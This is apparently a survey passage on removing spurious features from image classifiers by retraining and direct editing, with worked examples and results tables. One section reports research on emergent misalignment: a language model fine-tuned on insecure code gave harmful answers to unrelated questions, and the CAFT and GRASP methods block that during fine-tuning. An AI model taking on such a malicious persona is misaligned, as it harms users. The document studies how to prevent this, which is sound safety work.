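The gradient lists how much the output changes for a small change in each activation. If the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the concept vector is (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the penalty is 0.36. If training reduces the gradient's first number to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.01. The second number adds nothing to the penalty, so the network can keep using whatever else the second neuron detects.

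The vector would become inaccurate if the activations it describes changed, so RR-ClArC freezes the layer they come from and all the layers below it, and trains only the layers above. Dreyer and colleagues took their vectors from the last convolutional layer, so most of the network stayed fixed.

The penalty can also apply to a single class, which is useful because a feature that is spurious for one class may be essential to another. A timestamp is irrelevant to "tench", a kind of fish, but recognising digits helps with "digital clock". A-ClArC reduced accuracy on classes that respond to timestamps, while applying the RR-ClArC penalty only to "tench" did not.

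### Accuracy with and without the artefact

Dreyer and colleagues planted artefacts in three datasets, each in images of one class only. They brightened some hand X-rays in a dataset for estimating a child's age, hid a text message in the pixel values of some melanoma photographs, and put a timestamp on half of ImageNet's tench photographs. The fourth dataset, CelebA, has a natural bias. Its celebrities with visible collars rarely have blonde hair, so classifiers learn to treat a collar as evidence against blonde hair.

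They compared each method with ordinary fine-tuning for the same ten epochs. The table shows accuracy for VGG-16, first on the clean test set and then on images with the artefact:

| Task | Artefact | Ordinary fine-tuning | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from X-rays | Brightness | 78.8% / 49.8% | 77.8% / 69.0% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Skin lesions | Hidden message | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
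| ImageNet | Timestamp | 68.7% / 43.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| Hair colour | Collar | 93.7% / 82.8% | 93.0% / 90.4% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

They also tested a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artefact by an average of 18.7 percentage points across all three networks and four tasks, compared with 11.0 for A-ClArC. The baseline was fine-tuned for just as long, so extra training cannot explain these gains.

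RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points on average, but EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin lesions and 4.6 on hair colour. Dreyer and colleagues write that the method does not significantly hurt clean accuracy, which is true of the average but not of these two cases. They suggest such losses occur because the artefact's direction may overlap with useful features, which the penalty then suppresses too.

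An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises sensitivity to marked pixels instead of a concept vector. It helped with timestamps and collars but made no difference to VGG-16's accuracy on the brightened X-rays. Brightness affects every pixel, so the mask covered the whole image and contained no information about what to ignore. Concept vectors have an advantage here because they can describe an artefact that nobody could outline.

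### Vectors that point the wrong way

The usual way of finding a concept vector is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, but this often gives the wrong direction. The direction that best separates the two groups may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose a timestamp raises neuron 1 by 1.0, and the lighting in a photograph shifts neurons 1 and 2 by the same random amount. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels the effect of lighting, so a classifier trained to detect timestamps will learn a vector close to (1, −1). But adding a timestamp to a photograph moves its activations along (1, 0). The cosine similarity of these two directions is only 0.71, where 1 means identical.

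The error affects the penalty. If the network's gradient is (0.6, 0.6), its dot product with (1, −1) is zero, so the penalty is zero even though a timestamp still changes the output by 0.6.

Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by using a vector based on correlation:

concept vector = Σ (activations − average activations) × (t − average t)

Here t is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all labelled images. In the example, neuron 2 varies with the lighting but not with timestamps, so its positive and negative terms cancel and the vector points along (1, 0).

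To check the vectors, they added each planted artefact to images and recorded how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the correlation-based vectors were over 90% similar to the average change, while vectors from support vector machines and three kinds of regression stayed below 60%. Heatmaps were a poor guide to alignment, because all types of vector, even the badly misaligned ones, highlighted the right regions of the image for the planted artefacts.

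The correlation-based vectors also gave the best accuracy on images with the planted artefacts after RR-ClArC. The runs differed only in the vector, so the gain depends on which direction is penalised, not just on having a penalty.

### Learning concepts from a larger network

ClArC takes its concept vectors from the network that needs correcting, which may have learned the concept badly. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) instead takes them from a larger teacher network, DINO, which was trained on many images without class labels. A small network translates DINO's activations into the activation space of the network being corrected, where a linear classifier finds the concept vector. This requires only 50 to 150 images of the concept and its opposite.

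Their concept loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient of the loss and the concept vector. Unlike the squared penalty in RR-ClArC, it depends only on the gradient's direction. With a concept vector of (1, 0), gradients of (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) both give a concept loss of 0.6, while the squared penalty rises from 0.36 to 36. Adding the concept loss during training makes the network less sensitive to a concept, such as the grass around a cow, and adding one minus the concept loss makes it more sensitive. The concept vector can be recomputed during training, so the layers below it do not have to stay frozen.

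The final loss carries little information about what happens inside an earlier layer, so Gupta and colleagues replace it with a loss for that layer. They group each class's activations into clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. This loss is the average squared distance between an image's activations and the prototypes of its class.

They report better accuracy on handwritten digits whose colour or background predicts the label during training, and less age bias in a gender classifier. The gender classifier's concept images included examples that break the link between age and gender. Such examples are rare in the training set, so the fairest baseline would receive the same images without the concept loss.

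### Language-guided concept vectors

*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP instead of labelled concept images. CLIP scores how well a description of the concept fits each of about 1,000 images, and the method then looks for a vector in the classifier whose similarity to the images' activations matches these scores.

The two networks produce scores on different scales, so the method first rescales CLIP's. Suppose CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and similarities in the classifier average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.24 is two standard deviations above average, so it becomes 0.70. This step is essential. In a test on Broden's concepts, where each vector also had ten example images, ordinary concept vectors in a ResNet-18 recognised their concept with 68.9% accuracy. Language-guided vectors reached 67.2% without the rescaling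 and 77.5% with it and two further refinements.

To retrain a classifier, Huang and colleagues match each class with a concept and give more weight to training images that fit the concept well. If a class had only two images, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3, their weights would be 1.20 and 0.80. Only the final layer changes, over 20 epochs. The results on ImageNet include their test of concept distillation and a control, ordinary distillation, in which the final layer learns to imitate CLIP's predictions:

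| Network | Original | Concept distillation | Ordinary distillation | LG-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 69.46% | 69.93% | 70.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 75.77% | 76.27% | 76.47% |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.60% | 75.46% | 75.99% | 76.28% |
| ViT-B | 81.07% | 80.86% | 81.15% | 81.38% |

Across the study's nine networks, LG-CAV added 0.39 points on average and ordinary distillation added 0.17. A good part of the gain may therefore come from access to CLIP, regardless of the concepts. The remaining 0.22 points is a small gain, but it is larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.06 points in the four networks for which Huang and colleagues report it.

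It is also doubtful whether the remaining gain comes from concepts in the usual sense. ImageNet has too many classes for hand-written descriptions, so the "concept" for each class was a phrase such as "a photo of class A, not B", where B is the class that the network most often confuses with A. From this, the network learns which images of a class are typical according to CLIP, not which parts or materials belong to the class. For a subset of 40 classes, Huang and colleagues wrote real descriptions, such as a cat with orange, gold and red stripes for "tiger cat". Accuracy on this subset rose by up to 0.91 points, but they did not compare this with ordinary distillation.

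Concept distillation lowered accuracy in all nine networks, by 0.23 points on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that forcing a class's gradient towards one concept interferes with other concepts that the class legitimately depends on. However, they used the method for a different purpose from the original study, in which Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to remove a known bias. ImageNet's ordinary test images do not show whether a network has lost such a bias.

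### Marking the regions that matter

Annotators can also mark what the classifier should use, instead of naming a feature to avoid. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) obtained such marks for more than a million images by asking people to label neurons. For each ImageNet class, they took the five neurons in an existing network that best predicted the class. Five people judged whether each neuron responded to the object or to something else. A majority judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron to be core, meaning that the neuron responded to the object. The activation maps of the core neurons then served as masks for the core region of each image.

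The accuracy of the masks depends on the labels. For each pair, people compared the maps of 15 images drawn from the 260 that activated the neuron most. They found that the maps highlighted the same thing in 95% of pairs. For training, however, Singla and colleagues also used maps from images that activated the neuron only weakly. La Rosa and colleagues found that weak activations often match different concepts, so some of these masks probably mark the wrong region.

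Core Risk Minimization trains a network to classify images correctly when noise covers everything outside the core region. Singla and colleagues added the noise in a random half of the training batches, because constant noise lowered accuracy on clean images. They also tried a penalty on the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the core region, similar to Right for the Right Reasons. All the weights of their ResNet-50 could change. The results are averages over four runs:

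| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the core region | Noise on the core region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| With noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| With penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combined method did nearly 12 points better than ordinary training when noise covered the surroundings, and it did no worse on clean images. Singla and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on core features. It did worse when noise covered the core region, whereas a general tolerance of noise should have improved its performance there too.

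Another explanation fits both results. During training, noise always marked the part of the image that didn't matter, so the network could have learned to ignore noisy regions wherever they are. This would help when the noise is on the background and hurt when it is on the object. The penalty alone avoids this problem because it adds no noise, but it gained only 2.4 points, not much more than the spread of about 2 points between runs. Testing the networks with a different change, such as a background taken from another photograph, would help decide between the explanations.

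Singla and colleagues want to keep spurious features in some cases. For example, the flame of a lit match can hide the matchstick but is still good evidence that there is one. Their method therefore reverts to ordinary training when no core mask is available.

In *TCNL*, Wang and Zhu (2022) built concepts into the network's structure. They asked 79 people which concepts mattered, then annotated heads, torsos, legs and shapes in photographs of mammals, and beds, sofas, shelves and seats in photographs of scenes. Each concept has its own convolutional layers, which are trained to keep enough information for another network to redraw the annotated part. The final classifier uses the output of all four sets of layers.

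| Network | Mammals, ordinary | Mammals, with concepts | Scenes, ordinary | Scenes, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 68% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | 74% | 80% | 75% |
| AlexNet | 76% | 82% | 78% | 83% |

Accuracy rose in all three networks for mammals but in only one of three for scenes. The datasets are small, with 2,500 and 2,000 images, and adding separate layers for each concept also changes the network's capacity. Wang and Zhu had a suitable control, a VGG-11 with the same structure but no concept training, but they used it only to compare how well the networks redraw the concepts and did not publish its accuracy. If it also reached 82% on mammals, the gain would come from the new structure rather than from training on concepts such as heads and legs.

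### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Language models can also pick up unwanted features from their training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training data presented the same kind of code as teaching material. The task was the same in both cases, so the harmful answers seem to depend on the malicious persona that the first dataset suggested.

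Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) the same year to prevent such side effects. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, CAFT takes a direction labelled as the unwanted concept and removes it from the model's activations while fine-tuning takes place:

new activations = activations − (activations · v) × v

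Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For v = (1, 0), activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2). Fine-tuning then has to reduce the loss without using that direction.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that someone has to know in advance which concept to label, and that removing the direction also removes anything useful the model had stored there. Their own method, GRASP, finds the direction without labels and leaves the existing activations alone:

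1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in how its weights changed.
3. Discard this model and start again from the original.
4. Fine-tune again, subtracting from each gradient the part that would produce the pattern.

The second step depends on the unwanted feature being the same in every example. Suppose each of 100 training examples pushes the weights by one unit in a shared "malicious" direction and by one unit in a direction of its own, such as one for a particular kind of security flaw. Together, the examples push the weights by 100 units in the shared direction but only one unit in each of the others.

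They also prove that, apart from sampling noise, the match between the pattern and the true one is at least 1 − 2m/(s√r), where s is the strength of the shared signal, m is the average strength of the task signal, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. If the shared signal is five times as strong as the task signal and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92. For a simple task with r = 1, the bound falls to 0.6, and GRASP may block part of the task.

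The test of GRASP used a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data trains the model to write code with security flaws, and the task score is the share of code completions that contain one. This score was 39.9% before fine-tuning. The harmful share excludes incoherent answers.

| Method | Labels needed | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | | 4.0% | 93.9% |
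| CAFT, directions from principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP kept 97% of the improvement in the task score and produced no harmful answers, though with at most 800 answers per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. With the labelled direction, only 0.6% of answers were harmful after one epoch, but harmful answers returned in the second as the model learned other ways to represent the persona.

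The other two tests used a much smaller model, and their results are less decisive. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 2.7% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful. GRASP reduced this to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the training data equally well. The third test used financial advice from Reddit, most of it from right-leaning posts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP limited it to 0.397.

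In the third test, the financial content also scored better with GRASP (0.99 out of 5) than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.77). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence that GRASP removes the political slant and preserves the task. But fine-tuning had lowered the score from the original model's 1.69, so GRASP may only have weakened the fine-tuning. The pattern it blocks accounted for about 63% of the variance in the weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps might also score between the original and the fully fine-tuned model on both measures. This explanation fits the coding test much less well, because the model there learned nearly the whole task.

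### Would a wrong concept have worked as well?

The most direct test of whether the concept matters is to repeat the training with a wrong concept. Researchers could compute the concept vector from shuffled labels, use the core mask of a different photograph, or block a random pattern of weight changes. The main comparisons for RR-ClArC, LG-CAV, Core Risk Minimization and GRASP include none of these tests. Dreyer and colleagues came closest with their runs using misaligned vectors, which kept the penalty and changed only the direction.

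Random directions are a common control in studies that remove a concept from a language model without retraining it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction associated with what it calls derailed responses. Removing that direction reduced derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 derailed responses in the first half and 23 in the second.

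This control is easy to pass. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that a random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction. In a layer with 512 neurons that is about 0.2%, so penalising a random direction would barely reduce a classifier's sensitivity to a timestamp. A concept vector that does better than a random direction must contain some information about the timestamp, but it could still be as badly misaligned as the regression-based vectors.

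A different real concept would be a stricter control. In the hair colour task, for example, researchers could penalise sensitivity to glasses instead of collars. If accuracy on people with collars rose just as much, the benefit would come from the penalty in general, perhaps because it makes the network rely less on any single feature. For LG-CAV, they could swap descriptions between classes, so that each photograph of a tiger cat is weighted by how well it fits the description of a bathtub.

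## Editing a classifier without retraining it

A direct edit changes only a small part of the network, so whoever makes it has to pick the right part beforehand. If they choose badly, the rest of the network cannot adapt to compensate, as it could during retraining.

### Sorting neurons into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, asked people which neurons in the last hidden layer respond to a class's object and which respond to something that merely accompanies it. Showing people every neuron for every class would take far too long, so they first ranked the neurons by importance:

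importance of neuron j for class c = average activation of neuron j × weight from neuron j to class c

This is the neuron's contribution to the logit, averaged over the training images that the network assigns to the class.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work platform, judged the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each neuron, they saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the images that an algorithm had altered to raise the neuron's activation. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the alteration strengthened only the wires. Five workers labelled each pair of neuron and class "main object", "separate objects" or "background", and the majority decided. They judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious. Core Risk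 Minimization took its masks from a later extension of this labelling to all 1,000 classes.

As in the ski resort experiment, the influential neurons were identified before they were labelled. But the workers judged whether the thing a neuron detects belongs to a class, which is a different question from the one behind Network Dissection. The answer can differ between classes. In an example from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), one neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Reducing only the neuron's weight to "monarch butterfly" would therefore be a better way to correct the butterfly class than switching the neuron off.

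The labels come from an adversarially trained network, one that has learned to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Altered images from such networks show recognisable features, while those from ordinary networks look like noise. But the labelled network is much less accurate than the ones people normally use. Wang and colleagues found that 89 different networks tended to depend on spurious features in the same classes, which is some reason to think the labels also apply to other networks.

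Singla and Feizi also tested standard networks by adding noise to the core or spurious regions of images. For the class "drake", noise on a spurious region lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on a core region lowered it by less than 5%. But over all the classes, four standard networks showed no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds of noise. It is therefore unclear how many of the labelled features would make a network predict the class when the object is absent.

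### SpuFix: subtracting a component from the logit

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for features that make a network predict a class when the object itself is absent. For example, a network may classify a bird feeder as "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the image. They labelled mixtures of neurons instead of single neurons, then used the labels to correct the logit, a method they call SpuFix.

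For a given class, let h be the list of all neurons' contributions, each one an activation times a weight. The logit is the sum of this list plus b, a constant that the network learned for the class. Let m be the average list over the class's training images. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the images differ most from that average. Each direction v is a list with one number per neuron, scaled to length 1, and the directions are perpendicular to each other. The average and the image's position p along each direction together give back the original list:

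h = m + p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … , where p₁ = (h − m) · v₁, and so on

Adding up the entries on both sides, and then adding b, gives the logit:

logit = sum of m + b + α₁ + α₂ + … , where α₁ = p₁ × sum of the entries of v₁

The sum of m and b are the same for every image. Each α is therefore the amount that one component adds to this image's logit compared with an average image of the class. SpuFix subtracts this amount for every component that people have marked as spurious, but only if it is positive:

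SpuFix logit = logit − Σ max(α, 0), summed over the spurious components

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of bees on a bird feeder, and its "hummingbird" class has only two neurons. Their activations are 2.0 and 4.0, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is zero. Their contributions are 3.0 and 2.0, so the logit is 5.0. Each neuron's average contribution is 1.0.

| Component | Direction | Position p | Sum of entries | α |
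|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder (spurious) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Other | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average contributes 2.0, so the original "hummingbird" logit is 2.0 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 5.0. SpuFix removes the feeder component's 2.8, which leaves 2.2. If the logit for "bee" is 3.0, the prediction changes from "hummingbird" to "bee". Both neurons contribute to the feeder component, so neither is a "feeder neuron" that an engineer could switch off.

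### Thirteen hours of labelling

A network with 2,048 neurons has 2,048 components per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues narrowed them to ten. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they altered a plain grey image to raise that component's α. They then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

One machine learning researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps for all of them. The researcher labelled a component spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class's object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps focused on it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher found 337 spurious components. After a second person checked these, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

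The method can reuse these labels to edit other networks. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the new network's contributions that varies most closely with α over the class's training images, and subtracts its positive part in the same way.

### Results on Spurious ImageNet

To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of photographs that show a spurious feature but not the class's object. They selected 75 photographs for each of 100 features from OpenImages, a collection of 9 million images. Two people had to agree that the object was absent, and at least two of four networks had to predict the class anyway.

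A network's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well its probability for a class separates real test images of that class from spurious photographs. The AUC is the chance that a random real image gets a higher probability than a random spurious one, so a perfect network scores 1.

| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
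| Robust ResNet-50 (used for labelling) | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| BEiT-L | 0.921 | 0.927 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

The gain is large for the network that supplied the labels and much smaller for ordinary networks. The ordinary networks had less room to improve, but ResNet-101 started at only 0.748 and gained just 0.047, so the transferred directions probably capture only part of the spurious features.

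The AUC is a good measure here because it depends only on the order of the images' scores. Subtracting the same amount from a class's logit in every image would make the network less likely to predict the class, but it would not change that order. SpuFix must therefore lower the scores of the spurious photographs more than those of real ones.

A more serious worry is circularity, because α determined which photographs entered the dataset and SpuFix subtracts α. Neuhaus and colleagues checked this on a small sample of thirty new photographs, ten for each of three classes, collected without using α or any network's predictions. SpuFix reduced the robust network's errors in all three classes. The number of bird feeders classified as "hummingbird" fell from six to three, canal scenes classified as "gondola" from eight to four, and US flags classified as "flagpole" from seven to zero.

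A classifier with a high AUC can still misclassify many images. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on a larger dataset had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwritten text as "quill". It was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills.

### Is the neuron the right thing to label?

Neuhaus and colleagues also applied their analysis to Singla and Feizi's network, which allows a direct comparison of neurons and components. For the class "groom", four of the five most important neurons responded most strongly to nearly the same photographs, but workers had marked three of the four as spurious and one as core.

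Part of this contradiction comes from the voting rule rather than the neurons, since three of the four votes were 3 to 2. Suppose each worker has a 60% chance of calling a feature spurious. A majority of five workers would then call it spurious 68% of the time, and four identical neurons would all get the same label only 23% of the time. Neuhaus and colleagues instead counted a component as spurious only if both of their labellers agreed that it was.

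If four of the five neurons on a labeller's list show the same thing, the labeller never sees other spurious features, and a stricter vote would not fix this. Components repeat each other less because their directions are perpendicular. For "groom", they showed the bride, ceiling lights, and trees or bushes as three separate spurious features. For "hummingbird", they showed the bird feeder, which none of the five neurons had shown.

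Perpendicular directions do not necessarily match separate concepts. For "hummingbird", one of the top components showed the whole feeder and another showed part of it. Each component also exists for only one class, while a neuron is the same for all classes, so people can check a neuron's label on any image.

The component seems the better choice for correcting a class's logit, because α measures exactly what the edit removes. A direct test would subtract the contributions of the neurons that workers marked as spurious and compare the result with SpuFix on the same photographs.

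### Rewriting a rule from one example

An engineer can also specify a concept by pointing to it in an image, without labelling any part of the network. In 2021, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, did this to help a VGG16 recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators:

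1. Take a photograph of a police van on a road and mark the road.
2. Make a copy in which snow covers the marked area.
3. Choose a layer. Record its input at the marked positions in the snowy copy (the keys) and its output at the same positions in the original (the values).
4. Change the layer's weights so that the snowy keys produce the values for the normal road.

Suppose the layer has two inputs, one for road and one for snow, and passes both on unchanged. A snowy position has the key (0, 1), and the edited layer should output the road's value, (1, 0), for that key. The new weights add the snow input to the road output and set the snow output to zero. A position with half as much snow, (0, 0.5), then becomes (0.5, 0), while a position with only road stays at (1, 0). In a real layer, the keys for different concepts overlap, so the method uses statistics of other keys to find an edit that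 changes their outputs as little as possible.

The edit used only one example, a police van, but it improved accuracy on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not improve it. Of 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, the network classified 92.27% correctly before the edit and 91.05% after it, a net loss of three correct classifications.

Another edit corrected a weakness in a CLIP classifier, which mistook household objects for iPods if they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. Santurkar and colleagues mapped the written word to a blank area, which fixed all the errors in a test with six images. Fine-tuning all the later layers also fixed many of them, but it damaged the network elsewhere, for example by making it associate the word "iPod" with the class of the training example.

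A larger test used segmentation models to find concepts in ordinary datasets and another algorithm to change their appearance, for example by making wheels look wooden. With three examples from a single class, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors these changes caused in other classes. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

The method needs more data than "one example" suggests. In the large test, Santurkar and colleagues used 30% of the transformed images to choose the layer and other settings, and they took the settings for the snow and iPod edits from that test. It is also unclear how much the marked region matters. Applying the constraint to the whole image worked even better than applying it only to the concept, perhaps because this preserves the rest of the layer's behaviour.

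### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, make the smallest possible edit, which changes one weight per class. To find the weight, they copy the network and train only the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background. They score each connection in that layer by how strongly and how exclusively it serves the feature. They then change the corresponding weight w in the original network:

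new weight = −(sum of the squares of the class's other weights + 1) / w

The edit changes one weight so that the new boundary for the class is perpendicular to the old one. If a class has the weights 2, 1 and 1 and the edit applies to the 2, the new weight is −(1 + 1)/2, or −1, so the neuron now counts against the class. The change can be extreme when the chosen weight is small. If it were 0.1 instead of 2, it would become −20. Hakemi and colleagues therefore allow a partial edit that moves the weight only some of the way. Moving the 2 halfway to −1 gives 0.5.

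The method was tested on three tasks in which a background or another attribute misleads the classifier. The "worst group" is the combination of class and feature with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men in a hair colour task where most blond people are women. The average accuracies below are calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
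|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| Hair colour | 48.8% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| Cats or dogs | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

On the bird task this is about as good as methods that retrain the last layer or more, but average accuracy fell by around 5 points on two of the three tasks. The method also needs more annotation than one might expect for an edit to one weight. The copy learned the feature from 749 labelled images in the smallest task and 202,599 in the largest. Choosing the best size for the partial edit also requires knowing which images belong to the worst group, to measure how its accuracy changes, although Hakemi and colleagues list their method as needing no labels for combinations of class and feature.

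Hakemi and colleagues also showed that editing one weight can reduce a class's accuracy to almost zero without harming other classes. Subtracting a large constant from the class's logit would do the same, so removing a subclass is a better test of the method. In a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, the method could suppress each digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no features of its own because it shares them with 8.

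### Projecting out a concept direction

P-ClArC is the version of Anders and colleagues' ClArC framework that works at test time. It uses a concept vector for the artefact and moves every image's activations to where a clean image would typically be along that vector:

new activations = old activations − (p − p_clean) × v

Here v is the concept vector scaled to length 1, p is the image's position along it, and p_clean is the average position of images without the artefact. Suppose v is (1, 0) for a timestamp, and images without one have average activations of (0.5, 2.0). The edit then changes the activations of a photograph with a timestamp from (3.0, 2.0) to (0.5, 2.0). The later layers receive the same value from the first neuron for every image, so they can no longer use that neuron to tell images apart.

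An inaccurate vector does more damage here than in a training penalty, because the edit changes the activations directly and there is no later training to compensate. If the vector pointed along (1, −1), the kind of error that Dreyer and colleagues found in vectors from linear classifiers, the same photograph's activations would become (1.75, 3.25). Half of the timestamp's effect would remain, and the edit would add a signal to the second neuron that was never in the image.

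P-ClArC also affects all classes at once. If it removes a timestamp direction from a layer, it also removes that direction for "digital clock". SpuFix can remove the bird feeder's contribution to the "hummingbird" logit without changing the other logits.

### Editing through a layer of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, each element of a layer stands for a named concept, and the classifier computes its prediction from that layer. Someone who wants to edit "snow" can therefore edit the element with that name directly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which revived this design, trains the whole network with concept annotations. The paper also reports results for linear classifiers, called probes, that try to read the concepts from an ordinary network after training. In one comparison, the average correlation with the true concept values was 0.84 for the bottleneck and 0.72 for the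 probes.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds a concept bottleneck layer to a finished network without retraining it. The layer computes concept scores from the network's activations, and a new classifier predicts the class from those scores. Setting a concept's weight for a class to zero changes every later prediction of that class. In a user study, participants saw the ten concepts with the most positive weights for a class and removed any that might stop the model from generalising, such as ones that seemed unrelated to the class. Their task was similar to that of Singla and Feizi's workers, but they judged words instead of images. Their edits could work as intended only if the scores measured the concepts those words named.

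A concept bottleneck can be highly accurate even if its scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bottleneck with enough concepts can preserve the network's information even if its concept scores are random mixtures of activations. The final classifier can undo the mixing and remain just as accurate.

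The added layer usually costs some accuracy before anyone makes an edit. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, compared an ordinary network with two kinds of bottleneck built on the same architecture:

| Network | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.28% | 62.41% | 64.63% |
| Concept bottleneck | 92.57% | 54.53% | 56.31% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 93.58% | 58.20% | 64.45% |

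The post-hoc version comes closer to the original because it adds a second path from the activations to the prediction that bypasses the concepts. This also limits the effect of edits, because a concept removed from the bottleneck may still affect the prediction through this second path.

Xiong and colleagues' own method, CBM-HNMU, is meant to avoid the loss by using the bottleneck only to correct the original network. The bottleneck imitates the network's predictions for a few classes that the network often confuses. The method removes the concepts that contribute most to the errors, then trains the original network for ten epochs to imitate the corrected bottleneck. This last step changes the network's weights, so the method as a whole is retraining guided by an edit. In one case, after the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", the network no longer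 misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea.

Xiong and colleagues compared removing selected concepts with removing random ones in two networks. Removing the selected concepts raised accuracy on the flower, bird and aircraft datasets by an average of 0.72 points, while removing random concepts raised it by 0.30 points. About 40% of the gain therefore did not depend on choosing the right concepts, and may come from the extra training or from CLIP, which supplies the concept scores. Training the network to imitate a bottleneck with no concepts removed would show how much of the gain comes from these two sources.

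### Correcting one prediction at a time

A doctor who disagrees with a classifier about a single X-ray may want to correct that prediction without changing the network. In 2024, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to do this in an ordinary network. They train a probe on a small annotated dataset to predict concepts from a layer's activations. When a person corrects a concept, an algorithm looks for new activations that agree with the correction and stay close to the old ones:

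minimise λ × (disagreement with the corrected concepts) + distance from the old activations

A larger λ enforces the correction more strictly. The later layers then compute a new prediction from the edited activations. In the paper's simplified illustration, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and the probe labels the animal timid and not fierce. Correcting these and two other concepts changes the prediction to "grizzly bear".

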